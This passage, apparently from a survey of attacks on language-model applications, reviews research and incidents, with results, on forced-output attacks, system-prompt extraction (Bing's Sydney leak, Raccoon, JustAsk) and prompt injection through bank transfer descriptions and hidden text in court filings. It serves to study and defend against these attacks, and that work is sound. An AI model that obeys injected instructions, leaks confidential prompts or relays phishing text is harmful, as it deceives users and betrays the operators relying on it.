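Each rate is for a single attack text, so the table does not rank the models by how well they resist attacks. Many of the texts contain the insult or something close to it, so the model was partly repeating its input. The model often recovered immediately, but it can't delete a token once the software has added it to the reply, so some replies contained the insult followed by an apology or a question about why the user had said such a thing.

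The third target was false information. LLaMA-2-7b-chat normally corrects a user who gets basic facts wrong. Under attack, it wrote that the president of the United States was Dwight Schrute, a character in the television comedy *The Office*, and added more invented facts. The success rate, again measured as an average share of the target text, was 83.18%.

### Why code and role markers affect the reply

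Language models learn from a lot of program code as well as ordinary writing, and what is likely to come next differs between the two. A rude message in a conversation is likely to be followed by a polite answer, but a line of code that defines a piece of text and prints it is likely to be followed by that text, polite or not. An attack that resembles code can therefore make the model less likely to behave as its developer trained it to in conversations.

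Brackets can have a similar effect. Some attack texts open a bracket and never close it, and the model begins its reply by completing the forced text and closing the bracket, as if it were still in the middle of the user's message. Other attacks include fragments that resemble the markers between the user's turn and the assistant's. Geiping and colleagues call this *role hacking*, because the model continues the text as though someone else were speaking. This behavior fits the finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that models infer the speaker more from a passage's style than from its role tag.

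The evidence for these explanations is mostly that the same tokens kept appearing. Across all of Geiping and colleagues' attacks on LLaMA-2-7b-chat, brackets, punctuation and a piece of the model's own role marker were among the most frequent tokens. GCG keeps whatever lowers the loss, so a frequent token probably helps, but its frequency doesn't show how. When they excluded code-like tokens from a search for an extraction attack, the attack became less successful but still worked, so an attack doesn't need to look like code.

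They also found *glitch tokens*, which are in a model's vocabulary but were rare in its training text, so the model can respond to them strangely. Developers could remove these tokens by checking the vocabulary more carefully. The influence of code is harder to remove, because people want one model that can both chat and program.

### How long an attack has to be

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out a behaviour however rare training has made it. They give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and describe the model before it receives a prompt as a mixture of two sources of text:

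P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the initial weight of P₋, which must be greater than zero. The theorem also assumes that, whatever the prompt, the next sentence from P₋ has an average score of at most γ, a negative number. The two sources must also stay distinguishable. If we draw a text from P₋ one sentence at a time and divide the probability P₋ gives each new sentence by the probability P₊ gives it, the logarithm of that ratio must average more than some positive number β.

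Given these assumptions, for any small ε above zero there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. In other words, the prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad source.

The proof uses the prompt to change how much weight the model gives each of the two sources. A prompt that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊ is evidence that the text comes from P₋, so the model gives P₋ more weight when it predicts the next sentence. Each typical sentence from P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^β or more, so the required prompt length depends only on the logarithm of 1/α.

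In experiments on LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α was between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 20, the bad source starts with a weight of about two in a billion. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. Training that made the bad source a thousand times rarer would add only about one and a half sentences to that number.

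An operator's protective instructions also have only a limited effect. With some extra assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that the length of the prompt needed to overcome them grows roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. If the application instead generates n replies and shows the best-behaved one, the formula gains only a log n term inside the brackets, so choosing the best of 100 replies would add about one sentence to the prompt in the example above.

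The idea was tested on Llama-2-13B-chat. A second copy of the model was trained to behave badly on a trait labelled agreeableness, and sentences from that copy were used as prompts for the original. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted, and a protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. The second copy was only a stand-in for P₋, the badly behaved source in the theory, because nobody knows how to separate a real model into such sources.

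The theorem assumes that the behaviour comes from a source that stays bad after every prompt and never becomes indistinguishable from the good one. This assumption is missing when the theorem is summarised, as it sometimes is, as saying that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be brought out. The theorem also applies only to the next sentence from a model with fixed weights, not to a whole application. It doesn't cover measures such as limiting the length of messages or using ordinary code to check each reply before the dealer's customer sees it. A length limit isn't a guarantee, because the formula gives a length that is sufficient, and a shorter prompt may also work. The theorem doesn't give an attacker a practical way to find the prompt, although the experiment suggests that a good imitation of the bad source may be enough.

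Geiping and colleagues measured something similar by varying the number of digits in the target and the number of tokens in the attack. The attack length needed was roughly proportional to the target length, though it may have to grow faster. They regard this as support for Wolf and colleagues, and the two results are loosely consistent. If every extra random digit makes the target ten times less likely, each digit adds the same amount to log 1/α and therefore to the length in the formula.

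But this only weakly confirms the theorem. A fixed string of digits is not a general behaviour with its own source of text, and the measurements depend on how well GCG searches, since a short attack may exist even when GCG fails to find one.

### Jailbreaks, jokes and false statements

The 2024 survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by their disguise. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, whereas a prompt injection makes the user's text look like the operator's instructions. This distinction works for attacks that people write, but a string of gibberish generated by GCG looks like neither a harmless request nor an operator's instructions. Distinguishing attacks by the protection they defeat is more useful. A jailbreak defeats the model's safety training, while a basic attack may force output that safety training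 has no reason to prevent, such as fifteen digits or a sorting program.

Perez and Ribeiro's results suggest that the difference matters in practice. Their attack succeeded 70.0% of the time when the target string was harmless, 58.6% when it stated hatred for humans, and 49.3% when it called for killing humans. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned to avoid some harmful content but had little protection against the override itself. However, the strings also differ in other ways that might explain the results.

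Some attacks belong to both groups. Safety training discourages the insult, and the dealer doesn't want it on its website either. The survey's example of goal hijacking, in which a user makes a language tutor write fake news, could also count as a jailbreak. For the dealer, the practical difference between the groups is who can fix the problem. The developer can train the model not to swear at anyone, but only the dealer knows that this assistant shouldn't write sorting programs.

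When an attacker makes an application say something false, the type of attack depends on whether the attacker means anyone to rely on the statement. If a visitor makes the assistant say that Dwight Schrute is president and posts a screenshot, the attack is basic, because the visitor doesn't intend anyone to believe it. If someone plants a review that makes the assistant falsely tell buyers a hatchback has had a safety repair, the attack is misdirection.

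Basic attacks are hardest to distinguish from misdirection when the words are identical. Suppose a customer persuades the assistant to agree to sell a car for £1. This is a basic attack if the customer only wants a funny screenshot, but it is misdirection if they then take the reply to the showroom and demand the car, because they are trying to make the staff act on it. A test that checks only the reply can't tell the two apart.

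### Training models to put the operator first

The main defence inside the model is training it to rank the operator's instructions above the user's. The developer creates conversations in which the two conflict and rewards the model for following the operator's.

Under the ranking rule that Guo and colleagues define, a user's request fails only if it conflicts with what the operator wrote, so some basic attacks can still succeed. The dealer's system prompt tells the assistant to answer questions about cars and servicing. If it doesn't also tell the assistant to do nothing else, a request for a sorting program may not conflict with the prompt, and a perfectly trained model could write the program without breaking the rule. An operator who wants to prevent free use of the model therefore has to state the limits of the job, as the translation prompt in the HackAPrompt competition did.

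It is also unclear how training affects the length of a successful attack. In the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, making bad behaviour rarer lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, but making it more distinct from good behaviour shortens it. They estimated that β, which measures this distinctness, was about five times higher in a chat-trained LLaMA model than in the same kind of model before that training. They conjecture that training may make bad behaviour both rarer and more distinct. Their experiment tested general training from human feedback, and training on the order of instructions might have a different effect.

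How well a model resists attack also depends on how many attempts attackers get. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that researchers should report p, the probability that an attack succeeds, along with the number of attempts an attacker would need. It says 1/p attempts make success nearly certain, but that number is too low. If p is 1% and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give only a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 300.

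The test by Guo and colleagues allowed repeated attempts, and people made more of them per task against the trained GPT-5-Mini than against the original. If we count at most one success per task, they succeeded about once in 91 attempts before training and once in 444 afterwards. Training therefore cut the success rate per attempt about fivefold, compared with about threefold for the success rate per task.

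These are rough figures, because people learn from their failures and some tasks are easier than others. The test is also the developer's own and covers one of its smaller models, so it doesn't measure how well the strongest models of 2026 resist attacks. HackAPrompt's competitors needed about 13 attempts per success in 2023, but they had different tasks and could choose their targets, so the comparison doesn't measure progress.

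A basic attacker needs only one success to get a screenshot. If the dealer's assistant failed once in every 444 attempts, a visitor who tried ten times would have about a 2% chance of success. If a thousand visitors to the public website each tried ten times, the dealer should expect more than twenty successes.

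## Extraction attacks on hidden text

A visitor who can make the dealer's assistant print a chosen phrase may also be able to make it print text the visitor has never seen, such as its system prompt. This would be an extraction attack. Its success is harder to confirm than that of a basic attack, where the attacker knows the target string in advance, because the attacker has to work out whether the reply is the real prompt or something the model made up.

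Extraction attacks differ mainly in what they take:

| What the attacker takes | Who owns it | Why a text interface can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | The operator | The model reads it before every reply and can repeat what it reads |
| Other text in the context window, such as retrieved documents, stored memory or earlier conversation | The operator, its customers or whoever wrote the text | The application's code puts it in front of the model |
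| Memorised training data | The authors of the text, the people it describes, or the company that collected it | Training left some passages in the model's weights, and a suitable opening can bring out the rest |
| Properties of the model, such as which model it is or how its developer trained it | The developer, or an operator who hides its choice of model | They affect every reply, so many replies together give them away |

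Much of the research has focused on system prompts. They are convenient to study because a researcher can write a prompt, attack a model that has been given it, and compare the output with the original. They also have commercial value. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) explain in *PLeak* that developers often keep the system prompt confidential because an application's performance depends heavily on it.

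### The Bing Chat leak

In February 2023, a few days after Microsoft let the first users try its search assistant Bing Chat, a student named Kevin Liu got it to print its instructions. The instructions included the assistant's internal name, Sydney, and rules on tone, copyright and jokes. Willison (2023) quoted a rule requiring Sydney to decline requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

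At first nobody outside Microsoft could be sure the text was real. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the text might be out of date or made up by the model. Then another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the rules by posing as a developer at OpenAI, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. His copy matched Liu's word for word, as TechSpot's *Microsoft's Bing chatbot AI is susceptible to several types of "prompt injection" attacks* noted. Microsoft confirmed to reporters that the rules were genuine, according to BGR.

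Microsoft soon blocked the published tricks. Liu suspected that the company had only adjusted a content filter, and he expected other methods to keep working.

### How often system prompts leak

The Bing case was an anecdote about one product. To measure how often such attacks work, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, attacked 11 models with prompts they already knew, from three public collections. They wrote five simple requests for the hidden text and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. After sending the requests, their program picked the reply most likely to be genuine as its guess. They measured the leaked share of the prompt as

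|LCS(p, g)| / |p|,

where p is the prompt, g is the guess, and |p| is the number of tokens in p. LCS is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A guess counted as a success if this share was at least 90%.

By that measure, the attack recovered 67.9% of the prompts from Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model, and 95.2% from Llama-2-chat-70B. It recovered 86.0% from GPT-4, for less than a dollar per prompt. GPT-4 and the Llama models mark where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins, but those markers didn't prevent the attack. None of the prompts in this test told the model to keep them secret.

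Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Raccoon*, added such instructions. Their benchmark uses the prompts of 197 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that members of the public have set up for particular tasks. It has 42 single attacks in 14 categories, ten combinations of attacks, and 14 defence texts that an operator could add to a prompt. An attack succeeds if the leaked share is above 80%. For each model, the table gives the success rate of the best single attack, first without a defence and then averaged over the 14 defences:

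| Model | Without a defence | With a defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 99% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5-1106 | 84% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-0125 | 94% | 57% |
| Gemini-Pro | 95% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5-0613 | 91% | 61% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 95% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94% | 92% |

Longer defence texts worked better than short ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had given the two 1106 models stronger safety training. The later GPT-3.5-0125 leaked more, so an operator who relies on a defence text would have to test it again whenever the model changes.

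The 3% for GPT-4 also comes from fixed attacks, and Guo and colleagues' model, which scored perfectly against fixed injections, still failed against people who could revise their attempts. The way Wang and colleagues built the benchmark suggests the same weakness. They chose 200 custom GPTs at random and collected their prompts by hand, missing only three because of expired links or duplicates. If they got the prompts by asking the GPTs, which seems likely, then nearly all of these live applications leaked their prompts before the benchmark existed.

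### One attack text for any prompt

The attacks by Geiping and colleagues required far fewer attempts once the search for an attack text had finished. To make the task harder, they told the model never to reveal its instructions. Their best text had a success rate of 90.40% at making LLaMA-2-7b-chat repeat system prompts that the search had not used. This rate is again an average overlap, not the share of prompts that leaked completely. It was 54.70% for the attack that also had to email the prompt to the attacker.

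Other attack texts for the same model had success rates between 63% and 82%, depending on which characters the search could use. Attacks on two larger models succeeded somewhat less often, at 61.84% for LLaMA-2-13b-chat and 40.23% for Vicuna-13b. Many of the texts included words for position, such as "first", and terms that programmers use when software prints its own contents. The search apparently found ways to refer to the start of the context window, which would explain why one text works on prompts that were not used in the search.

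### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Language models can invent a plausible system prompt for almost any assistant, so an attacker needs a way to check whether the text they get is real. The usual method, which settled the Bing case, is to ask in several different ways and compare the results. If the text is the same each time, the model is probably copying it from somewhere, since invented text tends to vary.

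Zhang and colleagues turned this into a number. They trained a small model, f, on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction contains, given the other extractions from the same target. For extraction eᵢ the confidence is

P(eᵢ) = E[ f(eᵢ | the other extractions) ],

where E averages over different orderings of the others. The attack's guess is the extraction with the highest P. To test the method they measured *precision*, the share of high-confidence guesses that really matched the prompt. It was above 90% for the models they plotted, except for Alpaca-7B, where it was 80%.

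Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, after Anthropic had published a version of its system prompt. They extracted the prompt in several languages and translated the results back into English. The translations agreed with one another and mostly with the published text, but they lacked three published sentences and contained an extra one. Zhang and colleagues think Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the nine days between publication and the test. That is plausible, but a model might also leave out the same sentences every time, so agreement between attempts doesn't show which explanation is right.

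### Recent tests on deployed assistants and agents

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, gave the attacker's job to a coding agent. Their agent, JustAsk, chooses among 28 hand-written approaches, half of them single requests and half longer conversations. After each attempt it updates a score for every approach s,

r̄ₛ + c√(ln N / nₛ),

where r̄ₛ is the approach's success rate so far, nₛ is how often the agent has used it, N is the total number of attempts and c is a constant. The second term is large for approaches the agent has rarely used, so it keeps trying neglected ones as well as those that have worked.

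Zheng and colleagues ran the agent against 41 commercial models and report 100% success. That figure needs careful interpretation because they had no true prompt to compare with for most of these models. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts, using both the same approach and different ones, produced texts with an average similarity of at least 0.7. When they sorted the results by quality, they found actual prompt text from one model, descriptions of specific rules from 12, and only a basic identity and general principles about being helpful and harmless from 28.

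A model could give those general principles without having a hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through a service that forwards requests to them, and a model called this way may have little or no system prompt. It could still describe its training in much the same words each time. Consistent answers can also be false. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of these never gave the right one, however the agent asked. In a controlled test with a known prompt, more consistent answers were also closer to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.94, but that test can't show what happens when there is no prompt.

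The tests on complete products are better evidence:

- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disclosed 6,973 tokens of instructions in reply to a direct request. It then used persuasion to get the instructions of its own subagents, which had at first refused. For one subagent, the result had a similarity of 0.94 with a prompt that others had recovered from the program's files.
- The prompt that JustAsk got from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 with the prompt that its developer, xAI, had published.
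- JustAsk scored 0.872 on Gemini CLI and 0.671 on Codex CLI, two coding assistants whose prompts anyone can read in their source code.

A single request that asked the model about itself was enough to extract hidden text from 33 of the 41 models. With three attempts on Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that simply asked scored 0.801, compared with 0.756 for the full system. With ten attempts, the full system reached 0.889, while the simple agent's score did not improve.

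Zheng and colleagues also tested defences on four leading models with known prompts. The average similarity was 0.719 without a defence, 0.676 with an instruction not to reveal the prompt, and 0.587 with a long description of the attacks to expect. For Claude Opus 4.5, the short instruction slightly raised the score. These results are not directly comparable with the 3% in Raccoon, because Raccoon counts near-complete copies, whereas a similarity score also reflects paraphrases.

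Products have changed in ways that make extraction harder. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, describe what the user sees as

y = f(LLM(x | θ)),

where x is the user's message, θ is the system prompt, and f is whatever the application does to the model's output before showing it. In a plain chatbot f changes nothing. An agent may hide its reasoning and its tool calls and show only the final action. Li and colleagues tested an older attack on 150 prompts for GPT-4o, from personas of about 100 tokens to real product prompts of more than 4,000. It did worse as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and also when a script removed everything except the final answer.

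They then built an attack for these conditions that recovers an outline of the prompt and uses it to ask about each part in turn. On the chatbot, it recovered 30.89% of the prompts' key terms on average, compared with 19.96% for the best earlier method. They also tried it on six agents that operate phones, websites or desktop programs by reading the screen. The attack text was visible on a malicious web page, and the agent typed its answer into the page, where the attacker could read it. The new attack beat the earlier ones on these agents too, but all the tests used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026.

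### What the similarity scores hide

Estimates of how much of a prompt has leaked depend heavily on the measure used. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction for an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version with instructions to *refuse* each of these steps scores 84 out of 100 for word overlap, while a version with the right meaning in different words scores 27. The reversed version keeps about 95% of the original's words in order, so it would count as a successful extraction under the rules of both Zhang and colleagues and Raccoon.

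Li and colleagues prefer to compare the meaning of whole sentences, but this measure can also mislead. In one of their examples, the hidden prompt describes a warehouse assistant. An older attack got back an empty report form and a request for a product number, which scored 82.91. Their own attack recovered the assistant's tools and logic and scored only slightly higher, at 85.24. Across all the prompts, one earlier method averaged 62.57 while recovering less than 5% of the key terms. JustAsk's similarity scores come from different software, so the scales may not match, but a score of 0.6 could mean that the attacker has learned the prompt's topic and little else.

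Counting the key terms separates the two warehouse results much better, at 43% and 100%, but it doesn't penalise invented content. The text that scored 100% also included duties that were not in the original, such as checking supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. A fair test would measure both what is missing and what is made up, though an attacker on a live product can't measure either.

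### Retrieved documents, memory and earlier conversation

The model reads retrieved documents and stored notes the same way as the system prompt, so the same attacks can extract them too. In another experiment on LLaMA-2-7b-chat, Geiping and colleagues found a text that made the model repeat the entire conversation up to that point. With the dealer's assistant, such a reply could include the stock entries and reviews that the code had pasted in.

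Some attacks recover hidden text without making the model repeat it. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens often contain enough information to recover the hidden text before them. Every word in the context shifts these probabilities a little, and a model with LLaMA-2's vocabulary produces 32,000 of them at each step. An operator can prevent this attack by withholding the probabilities from users.

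Unlike a system prompt, the documents in the context window depend partly on the attacker's question. A question about discounts, for example, may bring in a memo on discounts. If each search returns three records, an attacker needs at least 100 questions to see 300 records. This kind of theft is hard to notice in the logs because no single reply needs to look suspicious.

Extracting text is an attack only if the person who gets it isn't allowed to see it. A customer who gets a dealer's assistant to repeat her own earlier messages learns nothing new. If she gets the previous customer's messages, the dealer has a serious leak, but the main fault may be in the code that put them in her context window. An attacker can also plant text that makes an assistant leak its user's data, such as an email that causes it to forward the user's inbox.

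### Training data and properties of the model

Memorised training data is in the model's weights and not in the context window. Researchers call a passage s of N tokens *extractable* if some opening text c makes s the model's most likely continuation of that length:

s = argmax over s′ of h(s′ | c), with |s′| = N,

where h is the probability the model gives to a continuation. The passage is *discoverable* if c is the text that came before s in the training data.

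Extractability alone is weak evidence that the model memorised anything, because an attacker may choose any opening c. Geiping and colleagues' 256-token attack made a model print random digits it had never learned, and a model could copy s from an opening that contains it. Discoverability avoids this problem because the training data fixes the opening. But testing for it requires a copy of the training data, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models, and N must be large enough to rule out a lucky guess.

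*Membership inference* is a less ambitious attack that aims only to determine whether the developer used a particular record in training. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) lists it among the threats to privacy. It can do harm without recovering any text. For example, if a model's training set consisted of one clinic's patients, learning that someone's record was in it would reveal that they were a patient there.

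The dealer can't remove a stranger's phone number from a model that another company trained. But if the dealer trains the model further on its customers' emails, it creates this risk itself, and every user of the assistant has some access to what the model memorised.

Attackers can learn about a model's training without recovering any of the data. Geiping and colleagues searched for texts that make LLaMA-2-7b-chat refuse to answer on any topic. The texts they found were full of requests for instructions on bombs, guns and other concrete dangers, which suggests that Meta's unpublished safety data concentrated on them. Some models named the wrong developer, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that those models' training text contained replies from other companies' models. Both inferences are indirect, since neither team saw the training data.

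To identify the model behind an application, Zhang and colleagues first obtained a good guess at its system prompt. They then gave that prompt to six candidate models and chose the one whose replies most resembled the application's. They were right for 71.7% of 60 test applications, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The method only works if the true model is among the candidates.

### Copying a model through ordinary questions

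A rival could send the dealer's assistant 50,000 normal questions about cars and train a cheaper model on the replies. The rival would get much of what the dealer paid for, but any customer could have received each of those replies. The attack extracts no hidden text, so the stolen copy can be compared only with the assistant's behaviour.

This copying fits the category badly, because the dealer objects to the number of replies and what the rival does with them. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal treat model stealing separately from the attacks they survey, but they define it as obtaining the model's parameters or training settings, and the rival gets neither. It seems best to treat such copying as a separate problem. The defences also differ, since the dealer would use quotas and terms of service, and hiding text more carefully wouldn't help.

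*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) presents a harder case. Its method, output2prompt, also uses only normal questions, but it reconstructs the hidden prompt from the replies. This is extraction because the attacker tries to recover a specific hidden text. A filter looking for suspicious requests would find none. The method has limits on complex products, and in the tests by Li and colleagues it recovered only 0.34% of the key terms.

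### Whether a system prompt can be a secret

Zhang and colleagues conclude that "prompts are not secrets", and most of the evidence supports them. Telling the model not to reveal its prompt fails too often, and filters that block the prompt's text in replies can also fail. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever five words in a row matched the prompt. It completely stopped their original attack on the three models they report. After they adapted the attack, it recovered almost nothing from Alpaca-7B, but 35.2% of the prompts from Vicuna-33B and about 72% from Llama-2-chat-70B. More capable models were better at following the adapted requests, so the filter may become less useful as models improve.

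Some companies have at least partly stopped trying to hide their system prompts. xAI, for example, publishes Grok's. OWASP still treats disclosure as a risk, and its 2025 list had a separate entry for system prompt leakage. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) cites that entry.

Some operators can object that they cannot keep valuable text out of the prompt, because the prompt is most of their product. Geiping and colleagues point out that many applications in OpenAI's GPT store owe their uniqueness to the system prompt, so anyone who obtains the prompt can clone the application. Wang and colleagues add that OpenAI planned to pay the builders of custom GPTs according to use, so a clone could take income from the original's builder.

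A leaked prompt may also help with later attacks. The prompts that Zheng and colleagues extracted from products included rules about when to refuse and what the filters cover, which could help an attacker get around them. Li and colleagues tried to measure this benefit as the success rate of a later injection with the extracted prompt, minus the rate without it. On this measure, their attack outperformed earlier extraction methods by an average of 6.0% on chatbots and 30.5% on agents. Those figures compare extraction methods with each other, so they don't show how much a leaked prompt helps compared with having none.

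The two sides disagree partly because they have different secrets in mind. A commercial prompt loses value gradually, so a defence that makes copying slower or less exact still helps the operator. A paraphrase of a password is useless to an attacker, but one exact copy is a complete loss, and the operator can't be sure that it will never leak. An operator may therefore reasonably try to keep a prompt confidential if a leak would not be dangerous. An operator whose only asset is the prompt is in a weak position whatever it does, because output2prompt and ordinary imitation both work from replies that the product has to give.

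### Protection outside the model

The most reliable protection is to keep the secret out of the context window. The dealer's assistant needs to send email, but the model doesn't need the mail server's password. The model writes a tool call with an address and a message, and the dealer's code adds the password when it connects. If the code also keeps the password out of error messages and tool results, even an attack that makes the model repeat every token it has read won't reveal it.

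Customer files need a different arrangement because the model has to read some of them. The code should take the customer's identity from the login and restrict the search to that customer's records before any text reaches the model. Instructing the model to discuss only the current customer's file is not enough, because the other files would still be in the context window or available through a tool call. If the model can choose the customer number in that call, an attacker only has to get it to write a different number. The code should likewise keep each user's stored memory separate.

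The assistant's access should also be limited when staff use it. When it summarises a stranger's email for a salesperson, it could look up anything the salesperson may see, and the stranger could exploit that access. The safest rule is to give the model only the records the task requires, even if the person using it has wider permissions.

The note on how far the sales staff may lower a price is harder to protect. The dealer could remove it from the prompt and let ordinary code decide whether to accept an offer, but a customer could still find the limit by making repeated offers. If the limit is a multiple of £50 from £10,000 to £12,000, there are 41 possibilities, and a customer who halves the range with each offer will find it in at most six. To prevent that, the dealer would have to restrict the number of offers per customer or pass offers to a salesperson.

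## Misdirection attacks on people who read the output

In this half of misdirection, the attacker uses the application's output to trick its reader into clicking a link, paying the wrong person or deciding a case differently. Keeping secrets out of the prompt does not protect a reader who believes the output. Unlike a basic attack, this attack fails if the reader ignores the false or slanted text.

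Models also mislead people without any attacker, for example by inventing a judgment that a lawyer then cites. *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note for judges from the intelligence centre of the state courts of Minas Gerais in Brazil (CIJMG), treats this as negligence, because the lawyer should have checked the judgment. By contrast, it treats hiding instructions to a model in a filing as a deliberate attempt to manipulate the case.

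A single false reply rarely shows whether an attack or the model's ordinary error caused it. Suppose a car dealer's AI assistant wrongly tells a buyer that a hatchback has a new timing belt, and the dealer suspects that a planted review caused the mistake. The dealer can ask the same question 100 times with the review in the assistant's records and 100 times without it. If the false claim appears in 60 replies with the review and 2 without it, the model makes this mistake about 2% of the time anyway, and the review adds about 58 percentage points. The same comparison would measure the effect of any attempt to bias a model's judgement.

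### A link inside a translation

In the translation example by Geiping and colleagues, a user asks LLaMA-2-7b-chat to translate what looks like a Chinese sentence, and the model replies with the attacker's web address. The text is 256 tokens found by a GCG search restricted to Chinese characters. A Chinese speaker would recognise it as gibberish, but the people most likely to paste it in are those who need a translation, and they probably wouldn't.

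Geiping and colleagues did this with two addresses. One led to a video that was probably in the model's training text, so the model may already have known the address. The other was new to the model. The new address is closer to a real fraud, because a thief would probably use one that was recently registered. The model has to get every character right for the link to work.

The experiment ends with the model's reply, and Geiping and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would click. In a related controlled test, they used a search to find 64 attack tokens that made a car dealer's chatbot offer a refund its instructions forbade. The attack had a 100% success rate across 50 sampled replies in a fixed conversation, but no customer read the replies, so the test measured only what the model writes.

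In the translation example, the attacker also has to put the gibberish where people will copy it. This step is unnecessary if the application fetches the attacker's text by itself.

### A phishing message in a banking app

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe such an attack. Their company, Blue41, tested the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The assistant answers questions about a customer's account by fetching her transactions and passing them to a model. Each transaction includes a description written by the sender of the money.

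The testers sent €0.02 to the target account and put instructions to the model in the transfer's description. The customer then had to open the app and ask a routine question about her recent transactions. The application fetched the transfer along with the others, the model followed the instructions in it, and the customer saw a request, apparently from the bank, to confirm her identity again. Imitating a trusted sender to obtain passwords or other details is called *phishing*.

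A phisher usually knows little about the recipient and has to imitate the bank from outside. Here the message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions. The attacker didn't need to know them, because the model had them in its context window and could write them into the message.

Bunq had already installed filters against prompt injection. Such filters easily catch a crude attack, but Vissers and Van hamme's description looked like ordinary transaction text on its own. They discussed several changes with the bank, such as passing fewer descriptions to the model and restricting links, and later checked that the flaw was gone. They don't say which changes Bunq made.

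This account comes from Blue41, which is describing its own work and sells the kind of monitoring that the article recommends. Bunq does not appear to have published its own account. Blue41's *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant* describes the same attack without naming the bank, and gives the transfer as €0.01 in a caption and €0.02 in the text. A security company has little reason to invent a flaw in a named client's product, so the attack probably worked roughly as described. It is unknown how often it worked or how many attempts it took.

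Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) later described a similar weakness at an unnamed business bank, where testers reached the assistant through the reference texts of two one-cent transfers. They wanted to take over the customer's logged-in session, not to deceive her with a message. In their demonstration, the customer's own question repeated some of the instructions, so the test is weaker evidence that a stranger could control the assistant through a transfer alone. It does support Blue41's more general point that text from a stranger's payment can reach a bank's model and affect what the customer's app displays. The bank reported a fix two days after the testers contacted it.

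### Hidden text in court filings

Some attackers want to influence a judgement rather than send readers to a false page. CIJMG gives the example of hidden text instructing a model to leave the other side's arguments out of its summary and mark the case as urgent. The text is usually white on a white background. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, explains that this can work because most software extracts the characters stored in a PDF and largely ignores their colour, so the model receives text that a person looking at the page can't see. Software that reads only an image of the page would miss the hidden text too.

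On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers about R$84,250, or 10% of the value of their client's claim. Hidden text in their petition told any AI system to contest the claim superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. The target may well have been the opposing lawyer's software, since contesting a claim is the defendant's job, though Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* describes an attempt to manipulate the court's AI tool. The defendant never filed a defence, so the text had none to weaken, but Sagin quotes the judge's view that the offence was complete once the text was in the filing, whether or not it did any harm.

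The lawyers denied trying to manipulate the court. They claimed they wanted to protect their client from improper use of AI, according to Volný's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*. Brazil's bar association suspended both but later lifted one suspension because a technical check had not confirmed that this lawyer had tampered with the electronic file.

A Connecticut court handled what seems to be the first American case, *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, that summer. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, filed a motion on 24 July with tiny white text that told any AI reviewer to agree with him. Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the filing on paper, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026). He let the lawsuit continue but banned Elliott from filing electronically. Elliott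 told reporters that the text was an "audit" of the court's systems (404 Media, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*).

Two cases reached Brazil's Supreme Court in September. Macia (2026) reports in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* that the lawyer in one case admitted what he had done and blamed "anguish". Cristiano Zanin, the judge in charge, denied using AI for his votes. The other case is harder to classify. Agência Brasil's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (2026) reports that a lawyer was fined R$5,000 for a filing with hidden text instructing the model to refuse every command. The text contained no request for a favourable ruling, and if it had worked, it would have made the court's assistant useless for that document, which is closer to denial of service than to misdirection. This lawyer denied writing the text and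 said that a colleague had given him the finished document.

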